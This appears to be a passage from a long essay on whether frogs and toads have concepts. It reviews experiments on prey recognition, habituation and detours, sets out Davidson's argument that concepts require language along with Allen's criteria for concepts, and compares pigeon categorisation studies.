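The pallium probably does more than store what toads learn. In *Effects of lesions in the medial pallium on instrumental learning*, Muzio, Segura and Papini trained toads of another species (*Bufo arenarum*) to go down a runway for water. Toads with a damaged medial pallium learned this as well as intact toads and toads given sham surgery, but they took longer to give up when the water stopped coming. Damage to this part of the brain therefore prolonged a learned response in the thirsty toads, although it had abolished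 one in the hand-fed toads.

### Telling one worm from another

A toad that keeps seeing the same dummy gradually stops turning towards it, an effect called habituation. In *Configurational pattern discrimination responsible for dishabituation in common toads Bufo bufo (L.)*, Wang and Ewert (1992) used this effect to find out which dummies toads can tell apart. They moved a cardboard shape around a toad until the toad turned fewer than three times in a minute, then swapped the shape for another while the toad couldn't see. If the toad started turning again, it had noticed the difference and wasn't just tired. Sessions usually lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Ten toads saw a given pair of shapes in one order, and another ten saw them in the reverse order.

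Most of the dummies had the same length and height, and all moved lengthwise like a worm, but they differed in details such as pointed ends, dots and stripes. Toads that hadn't yet habituated hunted all these shapes about equally. Toads can therefore tell apart shapes they normally treat alike.

The effect often worked in only one direction. Toads that had stopped responding to a black triangle moving base first turned towards a triangle moving point first, but toads that had stopped responding to the point-first triangle did not turn towards the base-first one. Wang and Ewert note that the order makes no difference in mammals. If toads simply compared the new dummy with a memory of the old one, the order shouldn't matter to them either.

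A simpler explanation is that some shapes excite certain cells more than others do, and a habituated toad responds only to a new shape that excites these cells more than the old one did. Wang and Michael Arbib had built a model of the toad's brain that worked roughly this way. The model correctly predicted that the preference between the two triangles would reverse for white shapes on a black background. It also predicted that toads would reverse their preference for a triangle over a rectangle when both were half the size, but they did not.

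Habituation also depends on place. A toad that ignores a dummy in one part of its view will turn towards the same dummy in another part, and the same is true of real prey. So the toad probably hasn't concluded that the dummy isn't food, because that conclusion would apply wherever the dummy appeared.

### Tongue or jaws

Frogs also distinguish between kinds of prey when they strike. In *Sensory modulation and behavioral choice during feeding in the Australian frog*, Valdez and Nishikawa analysed high-speed video of 126 captures by five young *Cyclorana novaehollandiae*. The frogs caught termites, crickets and waxworms with the tongue, and earthworms and newborn mice with the jaws. They tipped their heads down for earthworms, which are long, and up for mice, which are tall. A statistical analysis identified the prey from the frog's movements alone in 119 of the 126 captures.

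The frogs made at least some of these choices by sight. Just before the tongue touched the prey, a frog's head was already tilting up for a mouse and down for an earthworm. The prey's weight can't explain the differences, because a heavy mouse on the tongue should have pulled the frog's head down, but the head kept rising. Valdez and Nishikawa allowed for the frogs' growth, but every frog received the five kinds of prey in the same order over several months, so the effects of prey type and experience are hard to separate.

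Leopard frogs, the species used in the 1959 experiments, make a similar choice. Curtis Anderson found in 1993 that they catch waxworms with the tongue and earthworms with the jaws. He and Nishikawa later offered them earthworm pieces of different lengths. The frogs always used the tongue for pieces 1.5 centimetres long and the jaws for pieces of 2 centimetres or more, although all the pieces had the same smell, colour and texture. Not all species do this. Nishikawa has only ever seen cane toads use the tongue, even for earthworms, which they usually fail to catch that way.

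### One prey category or several?

A leopard frog has two perceptual categories of prey, one for each way of striking, but they don't correspond to kinds of animal. Two pieces of the same earthworm can fall into different categories, while a waxworm and a short piece of earthworm fall into the same one. The frog seems to be measuring its prey rather than identifying it.

A hunting frog first turns to face its prey and fixes its eyes on it, whether it will strike in the way it does for short prey or for long prey. This shared beginning suggests that the frog has a category that covers both. From the strike alone, it would be hard to rule out the more sceptical view that the frog has only separate responses to short and long things. Wang and Ewert also think that the system that distinguishes one worm-like dummy from another is separate from the one that distinguishes prey from everything else.

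Frogs are probably best described as having a single broad prey category and also registering the size, shape and position of each thing that falls into it. This adds to the evidence that frogs meet Newen and Bartels's condition about an object's other properties.

### Changing goals and changing movements

According to Ewert, a toad's mate is between large prey and small predators in size. During the mating season, toads attend mainly to objects of this size, and it takes a stronger stimulus than usual to make them hunt or flee. During the feeding season, a toad that sees prey and a predator at the same time flees.

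None of this requires the toad to use its prey category for anything except hunting. Like hunger, the season or the sight of a predator could simply strengthen or weaken the response to prey.

Valdez and Nishikawa describe a better example of flexibility, an experiment in which researchers cut the nerves to the muscles that push toads' tongues out. The toads learned to compensate with larger head and jaw movements, in as few as 44 trials over eight days. So the sight of prey can come to trigger movements it did not trigger before. But the toads were still trying to catch the prey, and trial and error could explain the change.

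### Getting round a fence

A toad that sees a mealworm through a fence often walks round the end of the fence to reach it. The toad must first turn away from the direct line to its food, which it would not do if it simply moved towards prey. Collett (1982), in *Do Toads Plan Routes?*, asked whether a toad works out such a route in advance. He used about 15 green toads (*Bufo viridis*), fences made of thin upright rods, and mealworms in a transparent box, with 50 to 100 trials in most conditions.

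Toads aimed for the gap in a 20-centimetre fence on 90% of trials. Collett then put a second, unbroken fence behind the first, which made the gap useless, but toads still headed for it about half the time. When he filled the gap or took the front fence away, they mostly went round, so the gap must have attracted them. He also joined the ends of the two fences with more rods to make something close to a cage. Toads went for the gap just as often, and once inside they could only turn round and come back out.

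The toads had noticed the second fence. They could detect gaps in it, and they went for the useless gap less often when the prey was further behind it. Collett concluded that toads extract surprisingly sophisticated information about where things are but use it simply. The prey, the gap and the ends of the fence each attract the toad to some degree, and it goes where the combined attraction is strongest. He found no sign that toads check whether a route will get them to the prey.

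Ingle suggested how the brain might produce a detour without planning. In his proposal, cells in the pretectum that respond to the barrier inhibit the prey-selective cells in the matching part of the tectum's map. The strongest remaining activity is then just beyond the end of the barrier, so the toad turns that way. Consistent with this proposal, toads with a damaged pretectum walk into the barrier.

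The jumping spiders that Carruthers discusses seem to do better than toads, because they often choose the one path that leads to their prey. Toads combine what they see of the prey with what they see of the fence, which is more than a reflex needs. But their mistakes with the double fence suggest that they don't reason about how to reach the food.

### Prey that keeps still

The 1959 claim that a frog will starve among motionless food must mean that frogs don't treat still objects as food. They can see still objects, since both frogs and toads can avoid a fence.

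This seems to be mostly right for animals hunting by sight. When a toad walks, the images of still objects move across its retina, and a healthy toad usually ignores them. The texture of a natural background helps it tell its own movement from an object's. Toads with a damaged pretectum snap at these images, so the signals from the eye are enough to trigger a strike at a still object, and the rest of the brain normally prevents it.

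But some amphibians can find food in other ways. Cane toads are known to eat pet food out of bowls, and some salamanders can find prey by smell in complete darkness. The 1959 claim is therefore wrong about amphibians in general, though it may be nearly right about leopard frogs relying on sight alone. Testing it properly would require leaving hungry frogs with fresh but motionless insects for days and ruling out smell.

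Even if the claim were true, it wouldn't show that frogs lack a concept of prey. People who have the concept of a bird still walk past well-camouflaged birds without noticing them. Similarly, a frog might fail to recognise a still beetle because it hasn't noticed it. We can learn more from what frogs and toads do about prey they have already noticed.

### Prey that disappears

A toad that sets off towards prey in the open has already fixed the direction and length of its walk. If the prey vanishes on the way, the toad still walks the same distance, so it doesn't need to keep seeing the prey to keep approaching it. But this could be like a person finishing a jump after the lights go out, where the movement is already under way and no longer requires any representation of the target.

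Collett's detour experiments provide a harder test. In one, he placed opaque screens behind the fence so that a toad lost sight of the mealworms after its first step or two. The mealworms were either 10 or 22 centimetres behind the fence. After going round the end of the fence, the toads turned roughly towards the mealworms, and they faced a more distant point when the mealworms had been further away. In one detour that Collett illustrates, the toad paused for 3.5 seconds before walking the final stretch towards food it couldn't see.

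This is the best evidence that toads use information about prey when no stimulus is present. The information was about a particular item of prey, and the toad combined it with information about the fence.

It is less clear whether the toad remembered that there was food at a certain place. Collett found that toads programme their detours before they start, so the toad might have stored only a set of movements, such as walking a certain distance and then turning by a certain angle. An experimenter could test this by picking the toad up during its pause and putting it down a little to one side. A toad that remembered the place would turn by a different angle, while a toad following stored movements would turn by the same angle and miss. Menzel and colleagues used much the same idea in their experiment with displaced honeybees.

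Toads can remember places for longer when the reward is water. *Telencephalic Neuronal Activation Associated with Spatial Memory in the Terrestrial Toad* (2016) reports that *Rhinella arenarum* toads learned to find water using the geometry of their surroundings, and links this ability to the medial pallium. If toads can remember where they found food in the same way, they might be able to use their prey category at a place where they fed yesterday. The water experiment doesn't show this, because a toad doesn't need to represent prey to look for water.

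### Expecting food

Another way to look for thoughts about absent food is to test whether toads expect it. Rats that suddenly receive a smaller reward than usual often perform worse than rats that have always received the small one, as though they were disappointed. In *Instrumental Learning in Toads (Bufo arenarum)*, Segura, Muzio and Papini (1995) looked for this effect in toads rewarded with water and did not find it. When the reward shrank, the toads' performance changed only gradually, as it would if rewards just strengthened or weakened a habit and the toad never compared what it got with what it expected.

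More recent experiments used food. In *Recovery-from-extinction effects in an anuran amphibian*, Mesich, Reynolds and colleagues (2021) trained fire-bellied toads (*Bombina orientalis*) with a video of moving crickets. Once a toad had snapped at the screen five times, an experimenter gave it a live cricket. Over three days of training, the toads took less and less time to make five snaps. When the experimenters stopped giving them live crickets, the toads slowed down again.

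In the first experiment, nine toads had their unrewarded sessions in a different enclosure, with its own floor, walls and smell. When these toads went back to the enclosure where snapping had brought them food, they snapped quickly again. The next day they were slow to snap in the other enclosure. So they had not forgotten their training or lost interest in the video. The sights and smells of each enclosure may simply have made them more or less ready to snap. This is a simpler explanation than that they expected a cricket in one place and not in the other, and it fits the results equally well.

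Mesich and colleagues also tried reviving the response with food, since in many animals a free sample of the reward brings back a response that has died out. Nine toads ate a cricket just before seeing the video, but they were no faster than seven toads that had not eaten one. If the toads had connected the cricket they ate with the ones on the screen, we might expect the meal to make a difference. But this group was unusually unresponsive, and 13 of the original 29 toads had already failed to learn the task. With so few animals, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Mesich and colleagues suggest that amphibians may have lost this kind of recovery as their nervous systems became simpler during evolution.

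### How much each finding counts

| Finding | Animals | Requirement it bears on | How strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toads learn to refuse bees but still eat mealworms | 34 common toads | Storing knowledge about a kind of thing | Fairly strongly for bees, weakly for prey in general |
| Toads that refuse bees also refuse their mimics | Southern toads | Applying that knowledge to new cases | Weakly, since a similar look or sound could explain it |
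| Hand-feeding widens the prey category until pallium damage reverses the change | Common toads | Revision by experience | Strongly for a change in what toads hunt, weakly for a change in what they think is prey |
| Toads habituate to one worm-like dummy but not another | Common toads, 10 for each order | Finer distinctions within the category | Strongly for telling the dummies apart, weakly for having separate concepts |
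| Frogs use the tongue for some prey and the jaws for others | 5 *Cyclorana novaehollandiae*, and leopard frogs | Representing other properties of the same object | Moderately |
| Hunger and the mating season change the response to prey | Common toads | Combining the category with different goals | Weakly |
| Toads learn new movements when they can't use the tongue | Cane toads | Contributing to different actions | Moderately, but always for the same goal |
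| Toads go round fences but also head for useless gaps | About 15 green toads | Use in reasoning | Mostly against it |
| Toads turn towards prey they can no longer see | Green toads | Use without a present stimulus | Moderately, and only for a few seconds |
| Toads mostly ignore still prey when they hunt by sight | Common toads | Recognising prey in different ways | Weakly against it |
| Toads adjust gradually to a smaller reward | *Bufo arenarum* | Expecting something absent | Weakly against it |
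| Toads snap faster in the place where they earned crickets | 9 fire-bellied toads | Expecting something absent | Weakly in favour |
| A free cricket doesn't revive snapping | 16 fire-bellied toads | Connecting the video with real food | Very weakly against it |

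## What the frog shows about concepts without language

If frogs and toads need a concept for anything they do with their prey category, then concepts don't depend on language. Donald Davidson thought that concepts do depend on language, and that no amount of skilful sorting could show otherwise. He accepted that an animal without language can tell colours and shapes apart, learn from experience and respond to new things as it did to old ones. He also accepted that we explain what frogs do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, and that we often have no better explanation. But he argued that someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might say that a missile wanted to hit the aeroplane, and this would predict its path quite well without being true.

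### From belief to speech

Davidson's main argument is about belief, because he thought that only a creature with beliefs could have concepts. Mice are good at telling cats from trees and snakes. In his view they still have no concept of a cat unless they can make sense of the idea of taking something for a cat when it isn't one. *Davidson’s Master Argument* sets out his reasoning in three steps:

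1. A creature that has any thoughts, including desires and intentions, has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of a belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of a belief has language.

It follows that a creature without language has no thoughts.

To support step 2, Davidson used the example of someone who believes there is a coin in her pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none. A loud noise could startle her whatever she believed, but to be surprised about the coin, she has to notice that her belief was false. Davidson took this to be a belief about a belief. He thought nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to surprises like this.

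Step 3 depends on where the idea of being wrong comes from. Davidson thought we get it from talking to another person about things we can both see, since each of us then has a use for the difference between how things are and how someone takes them to be. He admitted he couldn't prove this was the only way to get it, and offered an analogy instead. A man bolted to the ground can tell an object's direction but not its distance. If he can move, he can sight the object from two places and work out where it is. Davidson thought two speakers do something similar when they talk about the same object.

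The phrase "the concept of a belief" appears in both steps 2 and 3, and it is hard to find a meaning that makes both steps true. The phrase might mean understanding that other people can have false beliefs. Many psychologists think children can't do this until they are about four, but two-year-olds can already say what they want and where they think a ball is. If these psychologists are right, two-year-olds have beliefs without having this concept. Other psychologists think infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If they are right, the concept doesn't require language.

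The phrase could also mean something weaker, an understanding that things may not be as one thinks they are. Davidson's test for this was surprise, and infants seem to pass it. In 1992 Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy and put it behind a screen, then did the same with a second toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer at one toy than at two. Monkeys also look longer at outcomes they didn't expect.

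Davidson could reply that these infants were only startled, because a mismatch between what they expected and what they saw doesn't show that they noticed they were wrong. This is a fair reply, but by making it he would give up the only test he had offered that doesn't involve speech. He would then need some other reason to think that animals fail, which the argument was supposed to provide.

Toads haven't clearly passed even the weaker test, since they adjusted only gradually to a smaller reward. An experimenter could try something closer to Wynn's method by removing the mealworms while a toad was walking round a fence to reach them. Searching the empty spot would be some evidence that the toad had expected food there.

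According to Couto (2022), Davidson argued only that we could never be justified in saying that an animal thinks, and left open whether it does. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with his statement that a creature can't have a thought unless it has language. But the weaker claim may be easier to defend, because it rests mainly on a separate argument about how we describe what animals think.

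### "Fly", "bug" and "food"

Couto updates Malcolm's example of the dog and the oak tree with a dog called Fido, whose owner is the President of the United States. Fido wags his tail when his owner comes home, but he would do so whether he believed that his owner was home or that the President was. A person could easily believe one and not the other, and we could find out by asking.

The same problem arises when a frog snaps at a housefly. We could say that the frog took it for a fly, a bug or food, and all three words are true of the insect. But the words cover different things, so we can compare them even though the frog can't speak. If it hunts beetles the same way it hunts flies, we have a reason to reject "fly". Ewert's cardboard strips showed which shapes a toad's prey category includes, and most theories of function give some reason to include or exclude a pellet. Behaviour and function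 can therefore rule out many descriptions, even if they haven't settled which one is right.

The frog's behavior gives us little basis for choosing between descriptions that cover exactly the same things. Suppose "frog food" and "small animals that frogs can digest" are two such descriptions. Someone who understands both phrases might draw different conclusions from them, but we have no evidence that a frog draws any. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt that animals have thoughts at all. We could just as well conclude that the frog's representation is less specific than either English phrase, so there is no answer to which phrase describes it better.

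Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, suggests that once we know which distinctions an animal makes, we can describe such a representation at greater length and cancel whatever doesn't apply. He is answering some philosophers' objection that a dog can't believe a squirrel ran up the tree, because "squirrel" brings in distinctions that dogs don't make, such as that squirrels are closer to rats than to birds. For a toad, we might say "something about this size, moving lengthwise, to be caught and eaten", and add that we don't mean an insect or any particular species.

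This doesn't answer Davidson's point that beliefs come in networks. He thought that nobody could believe something was a tree without having many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn. Frogs presumably have no such stock of beliefs about flies, so they lack our concept of a fly. Whether they could have a much simpler concept depends on how large the network has to be, and Davidson said only that there was no fixed list of required beliefs.

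Davidson also thought that a solitary creature's responses couldn't settle what it was responding to. A fly causes an image on the retina, which causes a signal in the brain, and he thought only a second creature responding to the same fly could pick it out as the relevant cause. The toad is a good counterexample. Its tectal cells track an object's real size, and if it judges distance by moving its head, as Ewert suggests, it can do alone what the man bolted to the ground in Davidson's analogy can't. This doesn't give the toad the idea of truth, which the analogy was about, but it is a reason to connect the signal with the object rather than the image, and it involves neither language nor a second creature.

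### Animals that correct their own mistakes

Davidson required a thinker to understand that it could be mistaken. Allen (1999), in *Animal Concepts Revisited*, proposed a test that is easier to apply to animals. On his proposal, we can reasonably say that an animal has a concept of X if it:

- systematically tells some Xs from some things that aren't Xs;
- can detect some of its own errors in doing so; and
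- can learn to tell them apart better because it detects these errors.

The second condition is needed because an animal can't detect an error just by having another perception. It needs to compare its perceptions with a standard that is partly independent of what it is perceiving at the time.

Allen says that his conditions for having a concept are neither necessary nor sufficient. He compares them to a victim's blood on someone's socks, which is good evidence of murder but no part of what murder is. Parellada (2021), in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, finds the comparison misleading because we already know what murder is, whereas people disagree about what an animal's concept would be. He thinks Allen is proposing what we should count as a concept, and this seems right. If so, experiments can show whether a toad meets the conditions, but not whether they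 are the right ones.

Some ants remove dead nestmates from the nest, but they recognize the dead only by an acid that corpses give off, so they can't tell a dead ant from a live one with the acid on it. Vervet monkeys are better candidates for having concepts than these ants or a thermostat. They have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and the young ones make mistakes but improve with time.

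Allen also describes male vervets, which treat an infant less roughly when they can see its mother watching. Researchers hid the mother behind a one-way mirror, where she could see a male but he couldn't see her, and later let them meet. Her aggression towards him depended on what she had seen. After a few of these encounters, males spent more time inspecting the mirror than with the infant. Allen calls this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that the males had learned not to trust appearances.

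Toads clearly meet Allen's first condition. It is less clear whether the pond frogs meet the second. They snapped at bombardier beetles and then rejected them by touch or taste, much as people use touch to check what they see. But the frogs may just have had one response to the sight of a beetle and another to its spray, without registering that the first response was a mistake.

Toads that stop eating bees after being stung come closest to meeting all three conditions, because they change what they hunt in response to a bad outcome. But a sting can make a toad less likely to snap without the toad detecting that it misclassified anything. The toad may not even have made an error, since a bee is an animal that toads can eat. Refusing a harmless dronefly is a clearer error, but the experiments provide no evidence that toads detect it.

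Soto and Wasserman (2014), in *Mechanisms of object recognition*, use error-driven learning to explain much of how pigeons learn categories. Roughly, the link between a stimulus and a response grows stronger when the reward is better than predicted and weaker when it is worse. The "error" is a wrong prediction about reward, and the animal need not represent that it mistook a non-X for an X. If this kind of learning were enough to meet Allen's second condition, a great many animals would have concepts simply because they learn from rewards.

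Researchers who study whether animals monitor their own uncertainty have a similar problem. In *Animal Metacognition*, Smith, Beran and colleagues list tests on apes, capuchins, macaques, a dolphin, pigeons and rats, and acknowledge that in some of them, simple associations could make animals appear to monitor their uncertainty. Better evidence from a toad would resemble the vervets' interest in the mirror. For instance, a toad that had been fooled several times by a dummy might start to look at doubtful objects from a second angle before snapping.

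### Pigeons and photographs

Pigeons provide a much stronger case of sorting without words. In *Natural Concepts in Pigeons* (1976), Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable trained 11 pigeons to sort colour photographs. Four birds had to recognise trees, three had to recognise water, and four had to recognise a particular woman, whom a photographer had followed from time to time for about a year. The pictures included distant trees, small puddles, and the woman seen from behind or in a group.

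In each daily session a pigeon saw 80 slides, about half of which showed the target. During these slides, pecking a key brought food every 30 seconds on average. During the others, pecking brought no food, and the slide stayed on the screen until the bird had stopped pecking for ten seconds. After about 75 sessions, Herrnstein and colleagues ran ten sessions with only new pictures.

They scored each bird by comparing how fast it pecked at different pictures before it had received any food for them:

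p = U / (m × n)

where m is the number of pictures with a tree, for example, n is the number without one, and U is the number of pairs in which the bird pecked faster at the picture with the tree. With 40 pictures of each sort there are 1,600 pairs, so a bird that got 1,360 of them the right way round would score 0.85. A bird that was guessing would score about 0.5.

| What the pigeons had to recognise | Pigeons | Different pictures used | Average score on new pictures |
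|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 4 | 1,840 | 0.85 |
| Water | 3 | 1,760 | 0.79 |
| One particular woman | 4 | 1,600 | 0.79 |

The birds did better than chance in at least 103 of the 108 test sessions with usable data. Most did not mistake a stick of celery or a vine on a wall for a tree, or mistake the woman's husband in her scarf for the woman. When the experimenters chose pictures they themselves found hard, nine of the 11 birds dropped close to chance, so the birds were probably not relying on an accidental cue such as a noise from the projector.

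Herrnstein and colleagues could find no feature that all the trees in the photographs shared and everything else lacked. A tree might not be green, leafy or upright, and celery is green and leafy. The toad's prey category, by contrast, depends largely on two lengths and a direction of movement. Pigeons can also learn categories that meant nothing to their ancestors. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* mentions pigeons that learned to tell cubist paintings from impressionist ones.

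More important for the question of concepts, pigeons can use their categories flexibly. In experiments that Soto and Wasserman describe, pigeons saw photographs of people, flowers, cars and chairs. When four keys were available, they pecked a different key for each kind of object. With two other keys, they pecked one for people and flowers and the other for cars and chairs. The pigeons therefore put the same photograph of a person into a narrow category or a broad one, depending on which keys they had.

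After pigeons learn to give the same response to two kinds of object that look quite different, they also transfer new learning about one kind to the other. Soto and Wasserman conclude that the birds form a single representation covering both.

None of the experiments on prey catching shows a toad using its prey category for something other than hunting. Someone could test this by teaching toads to go to a particular corner for water whenever they saw a worm, and then showing them a beetle. If the toads went to the same corner for the beetle, but not for a moving object that they never hunt, they would be using the category in this way. If the training failed, that might not mean toads lack this ability, since they find it hard not to snap at worms.

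The pigeon evidence is also limited. Birds may not see photographs as we do (Dittrich and Adam, 2010), and accurate sorting doesn't show that an animal has the concept the experimenter has in mind. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer*, pigeons distinguished benign from malignant breast tissue with 87% accuracy on familiar images and 85% on new ones, though they presumably had no concept of cancer.

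*Categorization of echocardiograms by humans and pigeons* (Orr, Navarro and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which birds and people learned different things. Four pigeons learned to sort ultrasound videos of normal and abnormal hearts in which a computer program had coloured the main pumping chamber red. They failed without the red marking, even on videos they already knew and after the researchers had gradually faded the marking out. People who had learned the task with the marking could do it without. The pigeons had probably learned something about how the red patch moved, which was a good guide to the heart's condition while the patch was there. A toad that identifies food by the shape of a moving object relies on a cue in much the same way.

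### Categories, content and concepts without words

Prey detection in frogs and toads directly supports the claim that perceptual categories can exist without words, because a toad's brain sorts moving shapes even when the toad does not respond to them. Davidson would not have disputed this, since he allowed that animals discriminate and generalise. But the evidence counts against the view that we can group different things together only by giving them a common name.

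Recordings alone can't show that a state can be correct or mistaken without words. To identify a mistake, we also need a theory of what the frog's signal stands for. Theories based on biological function make no reference to language, and if one of them is true, a frog can be wrong without knowing that it could be. Davidson's argument is about beliefs, and a defender of these theories can agree with him that the frog has none.

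Such theories may also attribute content to too many things. Allen describes African acacia trees that respond to browsing antelope by making their leaves more poisonous. The trees also release ethylene gas, which leads other acacias up to 50 yards downwind to do the same within ten minutes. On Millikan's theory, he argues, the gas has content because it has helped trees to survive by corresponding to the presence of browsing animals. Presumably the content would then be false if the gas came from ripening fruit instead. People who find this absurd will want a stricter theory, but a stricter theory might also deny that the frog's perceptual states have content.

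To conclude that concepts can exist without words, we would also need a theory under which the frog's prey category counts as a concept. It does under Gershenson's theory, but under Block's it is probably only a perceptual category. Even if Block is right, the frog gives Davidson little support. Frogs have no language, but they also seem to lack the pigeon's ability to reuse a category for a new task, and perhaps the ability to recombine representations that Evans required. The lack of any of these could explain why frogs would have no concepts. To show that the lack of language is the reason, we would need an animal that has everything else a concept might require but still has no concepts.

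### Whether the frog is conscious

We could know that a frog has categories, content and even concepts without knowing whether it consciously sees the fly. Evans held that consciousness depends on a system that applies concepts. If he is right, a frog without such a system sees nothing consciously, but experiments on how toads sort their prey can't test his claim about consciousness.

On Millikan's theory, content and consciousness can each occur without the other. Acacia trees presumably aren't conscious, but their gas has content. Allen also describes Millikan's view that an exact copy of a person, formed by pure chance, might be conscious but would at first have no beliefs, because its brain states would have no history of helping anything to survive. Tests like Allen's concern what an animal can do with a representation, so a frog could pass or fail them whether or not seeing a fly feels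 like anything to it.
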